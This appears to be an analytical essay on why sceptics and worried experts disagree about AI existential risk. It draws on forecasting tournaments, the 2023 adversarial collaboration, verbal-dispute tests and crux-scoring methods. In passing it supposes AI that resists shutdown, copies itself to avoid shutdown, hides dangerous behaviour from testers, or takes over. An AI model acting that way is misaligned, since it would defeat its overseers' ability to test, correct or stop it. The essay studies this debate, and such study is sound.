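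Lohn applies this to the two groups in the 2023 study, giving the sceptics a probability of 0.1% and the concerned group 25%. The sceptics might hold [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] and the concerned [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998]. Both groups would then have the same Belief in catastrophe and disagree only about how strong the case against it is and how much they don't know. Nobody asked the participants for these numbers, and Lohn thinks their stated reasons suggest that their Beliefs did differ. But the example shows that two groups can give very different probabilities even when they agree about the evidence for catastrophe.

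Forecasters can reply that they have another way to show what a single number hides. In *Conditional Forecasting as Model Parameterization*, Molly (2025), who works at the forecasting site Metaculus, recommends asking people for forecasts conditional on several related events. The answers show which events matter most to each person, and whether two people disagree about how likely an event is or about what it would mean. They can also improve the original forecast. In Molly's example, an expert who first says 10% finds that her conditional answers imply 13%. The same questions would help distinguish the two Bens, since the one who knows almost nothing should expect to change his mind a good deal as he learns more.

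Probabilities also make decisions easier. If a precaution is worth taking only when the risk is above 5%, a Belief of 0.05% and a Plausibility of 99.85% give a government little help in deciding whether to take it. And when forecasters give probabilities for many events, we can check their accuracy, but it is much less clear what would show that a Belief was wrong.

Lohn admits that analysts have had more practice with probabilities, and that the rules for combining experts' views can give strange and conflicting results. For example, if two experts are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe and assign the rest of their certainty to no catastrophe, one standard rule gives catastrophe a combined Plausibility of 4% and another gives 32%. If they instead assign the rest to ignorance, their combined Belief in catastrophe is 32%.

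These are serious problems for anyone who wants to replace probabilities, but Lohn mainly wants policymakers to also ask how strong the evidence is that an event will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't. Forecasters can accept that, and Lohn reports that the researchers behind the 2023 study now think alternative frameworks, including this one, deserve more weight.

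## The case that the parties differ over words and causal models

Two people may also give different probabilities because they have different events in mind. Someone who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 30% may be imagining mass unemployment and war, while a friend who puts it at 0.1% is imagining that everyone dies. They might agree completely about the future. This suggests another explanation of the AI dispute, which is that people use its key words differently and, once they have sorted that out, disagree mostly about what causes what.

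### Banning the disputed word

The philosopher David Chalmers, in *Verbal Disputes* (2011), retells an example from William James. A man walks around a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving, so that the trunk is always between them. The man goes round the squirrel if "going round" means being north of it, then east, south and west, but not if it means being in front of it, then at its side, then behind it, because the squirrel always faces him. Once people notice this, they have nothing left to argue about. Chalmers calls a dispute verbal when it arises wholly because the parties disagree about what some expression means.

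Chalmers proposes testing whether a dispute is verbal by banning the suspect word and asking both sides to restate their disagreement without it. If they can't, the dispute was probably verbal. An argument over whether Pluto is a planet would end there, at least among people who agree about its size and orbit. But banning "killed" from an argument over whether Oswald killed Kennedy still leaves the question of who fired the shots. If the new wording contains another suspect word, they ban that one too. Chalmers thinks this eventually reaches a few basic concepts, perhaps including the moral "ought", that can't be put in simpler words. If people still disagree at that point, their dispute is real, and clarifying their words further won't help.

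People define "general intelligence" differently. The 2025 survey of AI experts defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. The joint essay by the *AI 2027* and normal-technology teams defined "strong AGI" as AI that can do virtually everything people can do. A system that outperformed the best human scientists at research but couldn't manage a shop would meet only the survey's definition.

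When Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the Riemann hypothesis, Gary Marcus denied that AGI had arrived, because Alpöge had guided the models for months. An opponent might say that anything able to prove the Riemann hypothesis is obviously AGI. If they stop using the term, both can agree about what the models did and how much help they had. They might also agree about what the same models could do alone, in which case they disagree only about what "AGI" means. But if one expects next year's models to need no mathematician and the other doesn't, they have a real disagreement, which they can settle by waiting a year.

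Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that people would know whether somebody had built AGI, even afterwards. In their guide in AI as Normal Technology, they attribute this partly to the vagueness of the idea and partly to poor measurement. Banning the word "AGI" removes the vagueness, because "can this system do a lawyer's job unaided?" is a clearer question than "is it AGI?". But the measurement problem remains, and a firm might need to use the system for years to find out whether it can do the job.

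### What survives of "superintelligence"

Narayanan and Kapoor also say in the guide that superintelligence is incoherent or impossible, depending on how one defines it. In their original essay, they objected to treating intelligence as a single scale on which humans and machines each have a place. If "superintelligence" means a point far up that scale, and there is no such scale, the word refers to nothing. But one can define it without a scale, as AI that beats the best people at every cognitive task. That definition is coherent, and such AI would be impossible only if some tasks leave too little room to improve on the best people, as Narayanan and Kapoor believe is true of forecasting elections.

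So the charge of incoherence depends on the definition, and a believer in superintelligence can avoid it by choosing a better one. She then has to defend many separate claims about what AI will be able to do. She might concede that AI will only equal people at forecasting elections. If it still surpassed everyone at research, engineering and strategy, it would fail the strict definition, but almost everyone who was worried about it would still be worried.

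The two camps would still disagree if they stopped using the word "superintelligence", so their dispute is not merely verbal. They could ask whether AI that improves itself in a laboratory would become able to do nearly every job in the outside world. The *AI 2027* team thinks it probably would, and Narayanan and Kapoor think it would not. The camps could also ask whether people could control a highly capable system without having aligned it, which doesn't seem particularly hard to Narayanan and Kapoor.

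Some of the disagreement does disappear when the terms are clarified. The word "normal" has caused a good deal of confusion, and Narayanan and Kapoor say they would ideally have called their essay simply "AI as Technology". They didn't use "normal" to mean that AI is mundane or that its effects are predictable. Much of what the two teams agreed on in their joint essay concerned strong AGI, which they had carefully defined. That is roughly what we would hope to see under Chalmers's test.

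People use the words for the danger just as loosely. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) found that both critics and worried researchers often switch between "existential", "catastrophic" and "extreme" risk without saying whether they mean different things. They propose using "existential risk" mainly for human extinction. The choice of event greatly affects how much people disagree. The two groups in the 2023 study were far closer on very bad outcomes over a thousand years than on existential catastrophe by 2100. But both groups used the same written definition of existential catastrophe, so loose wording can't explain their disagreement on that question.

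Verbal disputes can still be worth having. Chalmers notes that laws and contracts can depend on what counts as "murder" or "marriage", and that calling an act "torture" changes how people feel about it. If a government banned superintelligence, a court would have to decide what the ban covered, and the parties couldn't settle the matter by agreeing to drop the word.

### Where arguments about AI first diverge

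*Why They Disagree* looked for the source of the disagreement in transcripts of Lex Fridman's podcast, whose guests include many prominent AI scientists and executives. The researchers used language models to break each guest's argument into premises (facts, forecasts, causal claims, definitions and value judgements) and to supply premises the argument needed but the guest hadn't stated. They then compared optimistic and pessimistic conclusions about existential risk to find the "root" of each disagreement, the earliest conflict that didn't depend on another.

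The first version appeared in December 2025. A September 2026 revision covers 1,943 conclusions from 364 guest appearances and about 7,500 disagreeing pairs on existential risk.

| Type of premise | Share of all premises (2026) | Share of roots (2025) | Share of roots (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | 29% | 37% | 40% |
| Forecast | 11% | 27% | 26% |
| Factual | 39% | 19% | 19% |
| Value judgement | 17% | 1% | 11% |
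| Definition | 5% | 17% | 4% |

Guests state many facts, but facts are seldom where their arguments first diverge. About two thirds of these points of divergence, or roots, are causal claims or forecasts, and that share hardly changed between the versions. The figures for values and definitions changed too much to be reliable. In the first version, definitions were a common source of conflict and values almost never were, while in the revision values are more common than definitions. The method may also miss verbal disputes, since two guests who mean different things by "superintelligence" may never define it.

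Yann LeCun said that people can control AI's behaviour through design, while the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy said that controlling superintelligence is fundamentally impossible. LeCun compared AI to jet engines, which engineers made safe through decades of small improvements. Yampolskiy argued that modern AI emerges from a poorly understood training process rather than direct design, so developers discover some of its abilities only after releasing it. Each could accept the other's facts, but they disagree about whether gradual engineering or poorly understood training will matter more as AI becomes more capable.

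The first version found this contrast between design and emergence in every group of causal disagreements about existential risk. People who think in terms of design expect safeguards to improve along with the systems, while those who think in terms of emergence expect more capable systems to behave in ways nobody specified or tested for. The language models classified the conflict between LeCun and Yampolskiy as factual, although it could just as well count as causal, so the boundaries between the types are not sharp.

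Two human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments and found nothing invented. This suggests that the premises were extracted faithfully, but not that the models sorted the disagreements correctly. The two models that did the first sorting found the same conflict about three quarters of the time. The guests of one podcast are also not a fair sample of informed opinion.

A more serious problem with using the study against Fogelin is that it had no category for disputes about what counts as evidence. When the models invented a label such as "epistemic", the researchers reassigned the conflict to one of the five types, usually value judgements. One such conflict, between the chemist Lee Cronin and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, was over whether assigning a probability to AI doom is valid at all, which is the sort of clash that philosophers call deep. The researchers found only eleven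 invented labels among more than 19,000 conflicts about existential risk, but models told to choose from five types will usually choose one of them. The study therefore gives good evidence that people argue about causes, but very little evidence about whether deeper clashes lie behind their causal claims.

### Tools, agents and unfamiliar ideas

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* found a similar division in a survey of 111 people, two thirds of them academics and about a tenth AI safety researchers. Severin Field had emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at a leading machine-learning conference. Participants rated their agreement with nine statements and said how well they knew certain terms. Those who expected future AI to be a tool without goals of its own also tended to think that people could always switch it off and that others overstated the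 risk of catastrophe. Those who saw it as an uncontrollable agent expected advanced AI to develop a drive to preserve itself.

Everyone in the survey had the same definition of AGI, so different ideas of AGI are unlikely to explain the split, but different meanings of other words might. One person may say that a chess program has the goal of winning, while another thinks only conscious beings have goals. We can avoid the word "goal" and ask whether a system would look for another way to finish its task after people blocked the first. Someone who calls AI a tool and someone who calls it an agent could still give the same answer.

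Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity. Of the sample, 63% knew no more than the name of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with different goals would seek the same means. Among people who knew "scalable oversight", the problem of supervising AI more capable than its supervisors, 15% thought we could always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the others.

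That apparently large effect may not be due to knowledge. Familiarity with instrumental convergence correlated at only −0.23 with the belief that others overstate the risk, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in that belief. Worry may also lead people to read about the risk, rather than the reverse. The safety researchers, most of whom Field recruited through a fellowship in the subject, were both worried and familiar with its terms, so their answers alone could have produced part of the correlation. About 10% of the people invited responded, and they may differ from those who didn't.

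Field also ran an experiment that bears more directly on cause. Each participant read one of four short passages, three of them warnings about advanced technology and one an ordinary news article about AI. Concern rose slightly afterwards, but not by enough to rule out chance. Field takes this resistance as evidence that two robust worldviews exist. The evidence is weak because only 87 people reached this part of the study, about 22 for each passage, and a few minutes' reading does little to make people familiar with a subject.

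### Whether a causal model can be tested

If the main disagreement is causal, it might be an ordinary scientific one, because causal claims usually imply something one could check. Suppose one generation of AI models has 10 serious unintended behaviours and developers find and fix 90% of them before release, which leaves one. The next generation has 20. If developers now fix 96%, 0.8 remain on average, and LeCun's comparison with jet engines looks good. If they fix 93%, 1.4 remain, and the problems are growing faster than the safeguards are improving. Companies could estimate the real numbers by counting the unintended behaviours that turn up after release.

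Narayanan and Kapoor's model can be tested in the same way. They describe the core of their thesis as a causal framework in which a long chain of steps separates better AI from its effects on society, and they want researchers to test competing causal explanations of progress. If institutions are slowing adoption, a much more capable model should spread through hospitals hardly faster than the one before it. If weak models were the obstacle, adoption should speed up sharply.

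People sometimes admit that part of their causal model predicted badly. In 2021, Daniel Kokotajlo published an essay predicting what AI would be like in 2026. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, its technical predictions were eerily accurate, but its predictions about social effects mostly pointed in the wrong direction, and Kokotajlo conceded this in a conversation with one of them. This is modest evidence for their view that one can't infer AI's social effects from its capabilities. It is weaker evidence about AI far more capable than anything that existed in those years.

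A causal model begins to work like part of a worldview when its holder can always explain away evidence against it. Someone who expects dangerous behaviour to emerge can say that a sufficiently capable system would hide it from testers, so she would not be much reassured if they found less of it in each of ten successive generations. Someone who expects institutions to slow AI down can treat each case of rapid adoption as an easy one. Either might be right, but new evidence can no longer do much to test their models.

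The first version of *Why They Disagree* sorted the causal questions by how much evidence could help answer them. It said that experiments and simulations could address the effects of regulation directly and narrow the range of answers about human control, but that evidence largely couldn't settle whether the danger lies in AI itself or in human misuse. That seems too pessimistic, since investigators can often establish whether anybody intended the harm an AI system did. But they can't observe how a system that nobody has built would behave. To predict that from present systems, each side has to decide how far to trust a theory beyond the cases that have tested it, which is where the sceptics and the concerned group differed in 2023.

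## What happened when sceptics and worried experts argued for months

In 2023, the sceptics and the concerned participants had eight weeks to explain to each other how much they trusted theory. This was the second of two studies by the Forecasting Research Institute, which researches how to improve forecasts. Participants in both studies had time, moderators or money to help them persuade each other, but they ended up nearly as far apart as they began.

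### A tournament with prizes for persuasion

The institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022, shortly before ChatGPT appeared. About half of its 169 participants were superforecasters, and the rest were experts on AI, nuclear war, biological threats or existential risk in general. According to Hadshar, who wrote an account of the AI results with the institute, the process had four stages, and participants revised their forecasts and written explanations as they exchanged arguments with teammates. The organisers gave prizes for good explanations because they wanted participants to help one another become more accurate.

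The organisers used "reciprocal scoring" for long-range questions because they could not pay people for being right about 2100. Each participant predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say, and scored well if those predictions were accurate. This gave participants a reason to understand their opponents, but no direct reason to agree with them.

The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, which the organisers defined as fewer than 5,000 survivors. The median superforecaster gave 0.38%. For a catastrophe that killed more than a tenth of humanity within five years, the medians were 12% and 2.13%. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion didn't materially change either side's views. Even so, both groups gave AI the largest share when the organisers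 asked how they would divide an extra $10,000 among existential risks.

People with high reciprocal scores tended to see less risk. Among the top fifth of scorers, the AI experts' median for extinction was 0.24%, lower than that of the superforecasters as a whole. This is weak evidence that the people who understand others best worry least, because there were only five such experts, and the superforecasters were no better than the experts at predicting what experts would say. The superforecasters did better overall because they were good at predicting one another, and many of them had discussed forecasting together for years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two groups about equally accurate overall on shorter-range questions, which gives little reason to favour either side.

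Some participants blamed the format for how little opinions changed. In the discussion below the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, one doubted that written comment threads suited such complicated subjects and had wanted to set up calls. Another found the other forecasters' hurried notes hard to read and felt no connection with a dozen mostly anonymous usernames. A reader also pointed out that 51% of the experts had dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. If poor conversation was the problem, a smaller study with better conversation should have produced more agreement.

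### Eight weeks of one-to-one argument

The institute ran that smaller study in April and May 2023 and published the full report in 2024. A version appeared in the journal *Risk Analysis* in December 2025. For the sceptical side, Rosenberg and colleagues chose eleven people from the tournament who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% and had explained their reasons well. For the concerned side, they wanted eleven people who would probably put the chance of existential catastrophe above 10%. They started with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker that funded the study, then looked more widely among AI safety researchers and generalists who knew about AI.

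The organisers asked the sceptics to do extra reading, including a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky on why this could be humanity's most important century and other material that Open Philanthropy staff recommended. Most of the sceptics also attended three question-and-answer sessions with experts on AI risk. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 for the median concerned participant, partly because of this extra preparation and partly because the sceptics chose to spend longer on their forecasts.

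Every two weeks, each participant had an hour-long video call with someone from the other side, in which they summarised each other's views and then looked for cruxes. The researchers moderated about 35 of these calls. They also ran an online forum and stepped in a few times when an exchange became combative. At the beginning and end of the project, everyone estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100.

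| | Sceptics, start | Sceptics, end | Concerned, start | Concerned, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.10% | 0.12% | 25% | 20% |
| Mean | 0.54% | 0.46% | 28.4% | 23.8% |
| Range | 0.0000001% to 3% | 0.0001% to 2% | 4% to 65% | 2.4% to 55% |

How much the two groups converged depends on the measure. The gap between their medians shrank by a fifth, from 24.9 percentage points to 19.9. The median concerned participant's odds fell from 333 times the median sceptic's to 208 times, which is still a very large gap. The sceptics' median rose slightly while their mean fell, so it isn't clear which way they moved as a group. The groups nearly met at the edges, with the most worried sceptic ending at 2% and the least worried member of the concerned group at 2.4%.

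Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs. Three credited policymakers' and the public's response to AI, which had increased after OpenAI released GPT-4 that March. One went from 60% to 30%, partly for this reason, and the others went from 25% to 20% and from 21% to 18%. These three account for about three quarters of the fall in the group's mean. A fourth participant had learned more about how often other species died out after humans arrived. A fifth had moved some probability from existential catastrophe to an AI takeover that people survive, and the sixth gave no reason.

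Most of the change in estimates came from people who were reacting at least partly to the news. The discussions may still have contributed, since the participant who went from 21% to 18% described thinking more deeply about regulation, and an opponent might have prompted that. Among the sceptics, five raised their estimates and four lowered them, excluding one who had made a typing error at the start.

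### Whether they understood each other

Critics of the tournament had suspected that the superforecasters never properly understood the case for worrying about AI. To check this, Rosenberg and colleagues asked everyone at the end of the 2023 study for the three best arguments on each side. They then compared how people described their opponents' case with how the opponents described it themselves.

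Each side described the other's arguments well. Sceptics said that many things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out by 2100, that killing everyone is hard, and that theoretical arguments deserve little weight without real examples. The concerned participants attributed all three arguments to them. The sceptics, in turn, knew that the concerned participants considered alignment an unsolved technical problem, expected commercial pressure to make AI companies careless, and thought past cases were a poor guide to something unprecedented.

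But each side's summary of the other's case also left something out. The concerned group's own list began with the argument that humanity's survival would require many things to go right, and a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's online summary noticed that the sceptics' version omitted it. The sceptics argued that nobody has enough evidence to be confident that AI systems would want to harm large numbers of people, and the concerned group's summary had no clear equivalent. These omissions may matter because the sides disagreed a good deal about both points, and a missing argument can be the one that makes the others seem convincing.

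Rosenberg and colleagues asked participants how satisfied they were with the other group, but didn't directly ask whether the other group had understood them. Seven sceptics and six concerned participants were satisfied or very satisfied, while one sceptic and three concerned participants were dissatisfied. Some people complained that their opponents had misunderstood them. The report calls its evidence against misunderstanding as the explanation for the disagreement "moderate" in the summary and "strong" in the conclusion. "Moderate" seems right, because although simple ignorance of the other side's case can't explain a gap of this size, the study can't rule out a subtler failure to understand it.

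Ezra Karger, one of the researchers, said there was no evidence that participants would have agreed if they had spent 1,000 hours on the subject (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*). Nobody has tried this, so there is also no evidence that they would still have disagreed. Karger's team suggested that future participants might spend more time together, do more background research and meet in person.

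### What each side expects in the long run

Perhaps the groups understood each other but expected AI to develop differently over the coming decades and centuries. The strongest evidence for this comes from a survey that one participant suggested. Respondents estimated when AI would displace humans as the main force determining the future, with at least as much power over us as we had over other species in 2023. The concerned group's median answer was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450. Three of the eleven sceptics answered "never".

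Both groups thought AI would probably outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive domains by 2100, so it is surprising that the sceptics expected it to take another 350 years to displace us. They replied that the remaining few per cent might include many important tasks, as had happened with self-driving cars. They also expected AI's physical skills to lag behind its mental ones, and thought it would need physical skills to gain control of resources. Some expected AI to run short of useful training data. The median sceptic gave a 20% chance that by 2100 people would have developed powerful AI but not deployed it widely, perhaps because it cost too much or because they had decided not to, compared with a median of 4% in the concerned group.

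The groups may also have meant different things by powerful AI when they agreed about it. Karger told an interviewer, Rodriguez, that they might disagree about how much more able such systems would be. Their economic forecasts also suggest this. The concerned group's median probability that world output would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070 was 43%, while the sceptics' was 2%, and every sceptic gave a lower figure than every concerned participant. These forecasts only run to 2070, so they don't contradict the agreement about 2100, but they make it look less impressive.

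The survey also asked about a wider set of bad outcomes from AI, which included extinction, the loss of half the world's population, and a fall in average life satisfaction to below 4 out of 10.

| When a bad outcome first occurs | Concerned, median | Sceptics, median |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not by 3023 | 60% | 70% |

The concerned group expected that if AI went badly wrong, it would almost certainly do so this century, while the sceptics thought most of the danger came later. The sceptics' medians don't add up to 100%, which can happen with medians for separate questions.

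The two groups' totals over a thousand years, 40% and 30%, are close because the survey covered more kinds of harm and a longer period. For existential catastrophe by 2100, the concerned group's median was about 170 times the sceptics'. For the wider set of harms by the same date, it was less than five times as high, and over a thousand years it was 1.3 times as high. In percentage points, however, the wider definition increases the gap from 20 to 27, and only the longer period narrows it, to 10.

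Much of the dispute is therefore about timing, as Karger says, but not all of it. The groups were furthest apart on whether AI would deliberately cause human extinction by 2100. The concerned group put the chance at 12% and the sceptics at 0.02%. But the sceptics thought it slightly more likely than the concerned group did that people would misuse AI in ways that made life much worse (4% against 2%). They doubted that AI would acquire goals that gave it a reason to kill everyone, and that, even if it did, it would be able to kill everyone this century.

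The 2022 tournament also provides a rough test of how much of the disagreement was about when AI would become powerful. In a survey afterwards, participants estimated the chance of extinction assuming AGI arrived by 2070. If the groups had disagreed only about when AGI would arrive, their estimates should have converged. Among those who answered, the AI experts' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 2% to 6%, and the superforecasters' from 0.225% to 1%, so the experts' median was still six times as high. When the question allowed AI until 2200 to cause extinction, the medians were 7% and 3%. The disagreement therefore depended less on when AGI would arrive than on how quickly extinction might follow.

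These are predictions, so events could in principle show who is right, but most of those events are decades away. The different dates also need explaining, since in 2023 both groups had access to much the same evidence about AI.

### Default success and default failure

A concerned participant with the alias Teshi gave one explanation. Teshi thought sceptics list the events that would have to happen for humanity to go extinct, estimate the probability of each, and multiply. Teshi called this "default-success" reasoning, because humanity survives unless everything on the list happens. Many worried people use "default-failure" reasoning, in which they list what would have to happen for humanity to survive and multiply those probabilities.

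Two people can give every item on their lists the same probability and still reach opposite conclusions. Suppose each list has four items, and each item has a 50% chance of happening if the ones before it happen. The person who lists the disasters needed for extinction gets a 6% chance of extinction. The person who lists the successes needed for survival gets a 6% chance of survival, and so a 94% chance of extinction.

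The two sides can't both have described the same future correctly, because one success is enough to save us if extinction requires four things to go wrong, but one failure is enough to doom us if survival requires four things to go right. So they disagree about whether people could recover from a failure. If a company released an AI system with dangerous goals, several sceptics expected people to notice the harm and shut the system down, so that failed alignment would be only one step towards disaster. Teshi's side tended to think that once a sufficiently capable AI had the wrong goals, nothing later would help.

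Put this way, the difference sounds less like a clash of first principles. Whether people can recover from a failure is a causal question, and smaller AI incidents provide some evidence about it. But to apply that evidence to much stronger systems, each side has to rely on a general view of what makes a good forecast.

The participants in the 2023 study differed considerably in their general views. A sceptic with the alias Blake said in one call that "whenever theory hits reality, reality usually overwhelms theory", unless the theory has a firm basis in something like mathematics. Three sceptics said their main disagreement with the other side was about the long chain of events that extinction would require. A concerned participant with the alias Wesley thought past cases were less useful for AI than for most subjects, so preferred to argue about AI directly. Wesley agreed that the future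 could go many ways, but thought that "very few of them leave humans alive".

Readers of the institute's summary raised two good objections to calling this a difference in worldview. One pointed out that nobody knows whether the concerned participants trust long theoretical arguments in general. If they trust them only about AI, they may be making an exception for an idea they are attached to. Another reader suggested that the concerned participants' position forces them to argue this way. Humanity has never gone extinct, so a sceptic can point to the past, while anyone who predicts extinction needs theory to explain why the future will be different, whatever kind of argument they usually prefer.

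Someone replied that this doesn't make the arguments more reliable, since long and complicated arguments about the future are usually wrong. The reply is fair, but it is about who is right. If the second objection is correct, the concerned participants' reliance on theory is partly a result of their beliefs, so it can't fully explain those beliefs.

The 2022 tournament provides some evidence that the difference extends beyond AI. People who gave higher estimates of risk from AI also tended to give higher estimates for biological threats and nuclear weapons. Karger suggested that they might see the world as more fragile in general. This fits the worldview explanation, but it is not evidence about trust in theory. The pattern could also reflect people's social circles. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, which takes existential risks very seriously,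 compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Researchers would have to ask the same people about unrelated subjects to find out whether trust in theory is a general trait, and Rosenberg and colleagues list this among the projects they would like to see.

### How much the failure to converge can show

Rosenberg and colleagues concluded that the groups seemed to have fundamental disagreements about worldview that went beyond AI. They based this on how participants argued, and said a detailed analysis was beyond the project's scope. This reading is plausible, but they tested it less directly than they tested whether the groups understood each other.

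The two sides talked for eight weeks and hardly changed their views, but this is a poor guide to how often thoughtful people change their minds about AI. The organisers selected people who were unlikely to do so. All eleven sceptics had been through the 2022 tournament and had still put the risk of extinction below 1%, so a superforecaster whom the worried experts had persuaded in 2022 could not have joined the sceptical side in 2023. For the worried side, the organisers looked for people who could present the case for concern clearly, and such people have often defended it before. These choices were sensible for a study of what the strongest disagreement looks like.

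Open Philanthropy's staff also recommended or approved participants for the concerned side, and its researchers were to help judge whether AI had caused a catastrophe. Its role in selection had an advantage, because critics had complained that the tournament lacked people who could argue the case for AI risk well. But the concerned group may have reflected one funder's idea of a good advocate, and people from outside that circle might have had different reasons for concern or been easier to persuade. With only eleven people on each side, a few different choices could have changed the medians considerably.

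The study also had no control group and took place during two unusually eventful months for AI, so we can't tell how much the discussions changed the estimates. Eleven similar worried people who followed the news that spring without joining any debate might have lowered their estimates by just as much. They might equally have raised them, in which case the discussions had a larger effect than the measured change.

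*Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports a survey of scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations on other subjects. About 34% said they or their opponent had changed their beliefs, 24% said neither had, and 41% said it was complicated. Many in the last group thought the work had clarified when each theory applied, without showing that either was wrong.

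As a rough calculation, suppose deep disagreements leave people unmoved 95% of the time, and ordinary ones leave them without a clear change 65% of the time, the share of scholars who answered "no" or "complicated". A failure to converge would then be about 1.5 times as likely in a deep disagreement as in an ordinary one. Someone who had thought the AI dispute equally likely to be deep or ordinary should now put the probability that it is deep at only 59%. Even that is probably too high, because scholars in such collaborations can often run an experiment together, while the AI participants could only exchange arguments about a future that nobody could observe.

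Rosenberg and colleagues make a similar point. The groups began with different priors, and reading and discussion gave them little new evidence about what AI would do, so it isn't surprising that their views didn't change much. This explanation still allows that some evidence could bring the two sides together.

Karger and colleagues offer a less flattering explanation for the tournament's results. Forecasters who know they'll soon be proved right or wrong have a strong reason to look for evidence against their own views. When the question concerns 2100, they run little risk of embarrassment and may look mainly for evidence that supports what they already believe. In support of this explanation, the researchers found that people who were very worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not the near future, and overestimated how worried other participants were about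 the long run.

The overestimates do suggest bias, since participants could in principle have learned what others thought. The pattern of forecasts is weaker evidence, because an unbiased person who thinks AI will become dangerous only when it is much more capable should also make ordinary forecasts for the next few years and alarming ones for later. The temptation probably affects both sides, since a superforecaster who dismisses the risk will not live to see a forecast for 2100 proved wrong either. If Karger and colleagues are right, the remedy is to find questions about AI that will have answers soon, and more debate about the end of the century would do little good.

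### An audience that did move

Some people do change their minds about AI after hearing arguments, sometimes within an hour. In March 2026, Nate Soares gave a public talk at Harvard based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports how the audience's opinions changed. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13.

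About 180 people attended, and 89 answered the same anonymous questions before and after. The main question asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction or something similarly permanent and severe if nobody outside the AI companies did much to restrain them. The median answer, chosen from seven ranges, rose one range, from 40–60% to 60–80%, and the mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most people kept the same answer. Of the 35 who changed theirs, 29 became more worried and 6 became less worried.

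| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | More worried | Less worried | Mean change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

People who already knew the arguments were much less likely to change their views. Their starting opinions don't explain this, because they began about as worried as the newcomers. The experts' slight drop means very little, since it comes from two people.

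The study is weak evidence about persuasion in general. Soares measured the effect of his own talk. The audience had chosen to attend an event with an alarming title and were already far more worried than AI researchers in a 2023 survey, whose median answer to a similar question was 5%. Some may have felt they ought to report more concern after listening to him. Nobody checked whether the change lasted, and no comparison group heard a different speaker. People also rated their earlier familiarity only after the event, so someone who found it eye-opening might have decided they had known little before.

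Still, the pattern is what one would expect if arguments work as information, since a person who hears a good argument for the tenth time learns nothing new from it. By April 2023, every sceptic in the adversarial collaboration had spent months in a tournament where AI risk was a major topic. Perhaps the arguments had already had their full effect, in which case the failure to converge mainly shows that the two sides had run out of new arguments.

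The tournament makes this harder to believe. Some of its superforecasters had presumably thought little about AI risk before 2022, yet as a group they hardly changed their views. They may have met the arguments only in hurried notes, whereas the Harvard audience heard a practised advocate in person. Or superforecasters may be less easily swayed than people at a book talk, and newcomers might follow any confident speaker. A talk by an equally skilful sceptic would help to distinguish these explanations. If it made newcomers much less worried, the shift at Harvard would be better evidence of the speaker's influence than of the strength of the case.

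## Which future events would change each side's mind

People who have run out of new arguments can still agree on what to watch for. Participants in the 2023 study spent much of their eight weeks trying to do this. They and the researchers came up with about 250 possible cruxes, and the researchers turned the most promising into 37 forecasting questions, all but one of which would have an answer by the end of 2030. For each question, participants estimated the chance of a "yes" and how likely they would then consider an existential catastrophe by 2100. They had about ten minutes for most questions and about an hour for four.

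### Two ways to score a question

Rosenberg and colleagues scored every question twice, once for how much its answer might change one person's mind and once for how much it might change the gap between two people's views. They did this because an answer that makes a worried person more worried is informative to her but can widen the dispute.

*Value of information* (VOI) measures how much one person expects the answer to change her estimate. Write U for the catastrophe and C for a "yes", as before. To compare two probabilities x and y, take

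D(x, y) = x log(x / y) + (1 − x) log((1 − x) / (1 − y))

which is zero when x and y are equal and grows as they separate. It is the improvement a forecaster can expect in her logarithmic score, a standard measure of accuracy, if she replaces y with x and x is right. Then

VOI = P(C) × D(P(U | C), P(U)) + P(not C) × D(P(U | not C), P(U))

A disaster scores badly if the person judging it considers it nearly impossible, however much it would alarm her. The researchers chose logarithms because they thought a move from 0.1% to 0.2% often matters more than a move from 15% to 18%.

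In one of the researchers' examples, Alice gives catastrophe a 20% chance. She thinks there is a 35% chance that AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030. Her estimate of catastrophe would rise to 28% if that happened and fall to 15.7% if it didn't. The question's value of information (VOI), calculated with base-10 logarithms, is 0.0045. That number is hard to interpret alone, so the researchers compare it with the VOI of a perfect question, one that would tell her whether the catastrophe will happen, which is 0.217 for Alice. The question about AI copying itself is therefore worth about 2% as much as the perfect question, which was a good score by the study's standards.

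*Value of discrimination* (VOD) measures how much the answer is expected to narrow the gap between two people. If their probabilities are a and b, the gap on this scale is

G(a, b) = D(a, b) + D(b, a) = (a − b) × (log odds of a − log odds of b)

and

VOD = G now − [p × G after "yes" + (1 − p) × G after "no"]

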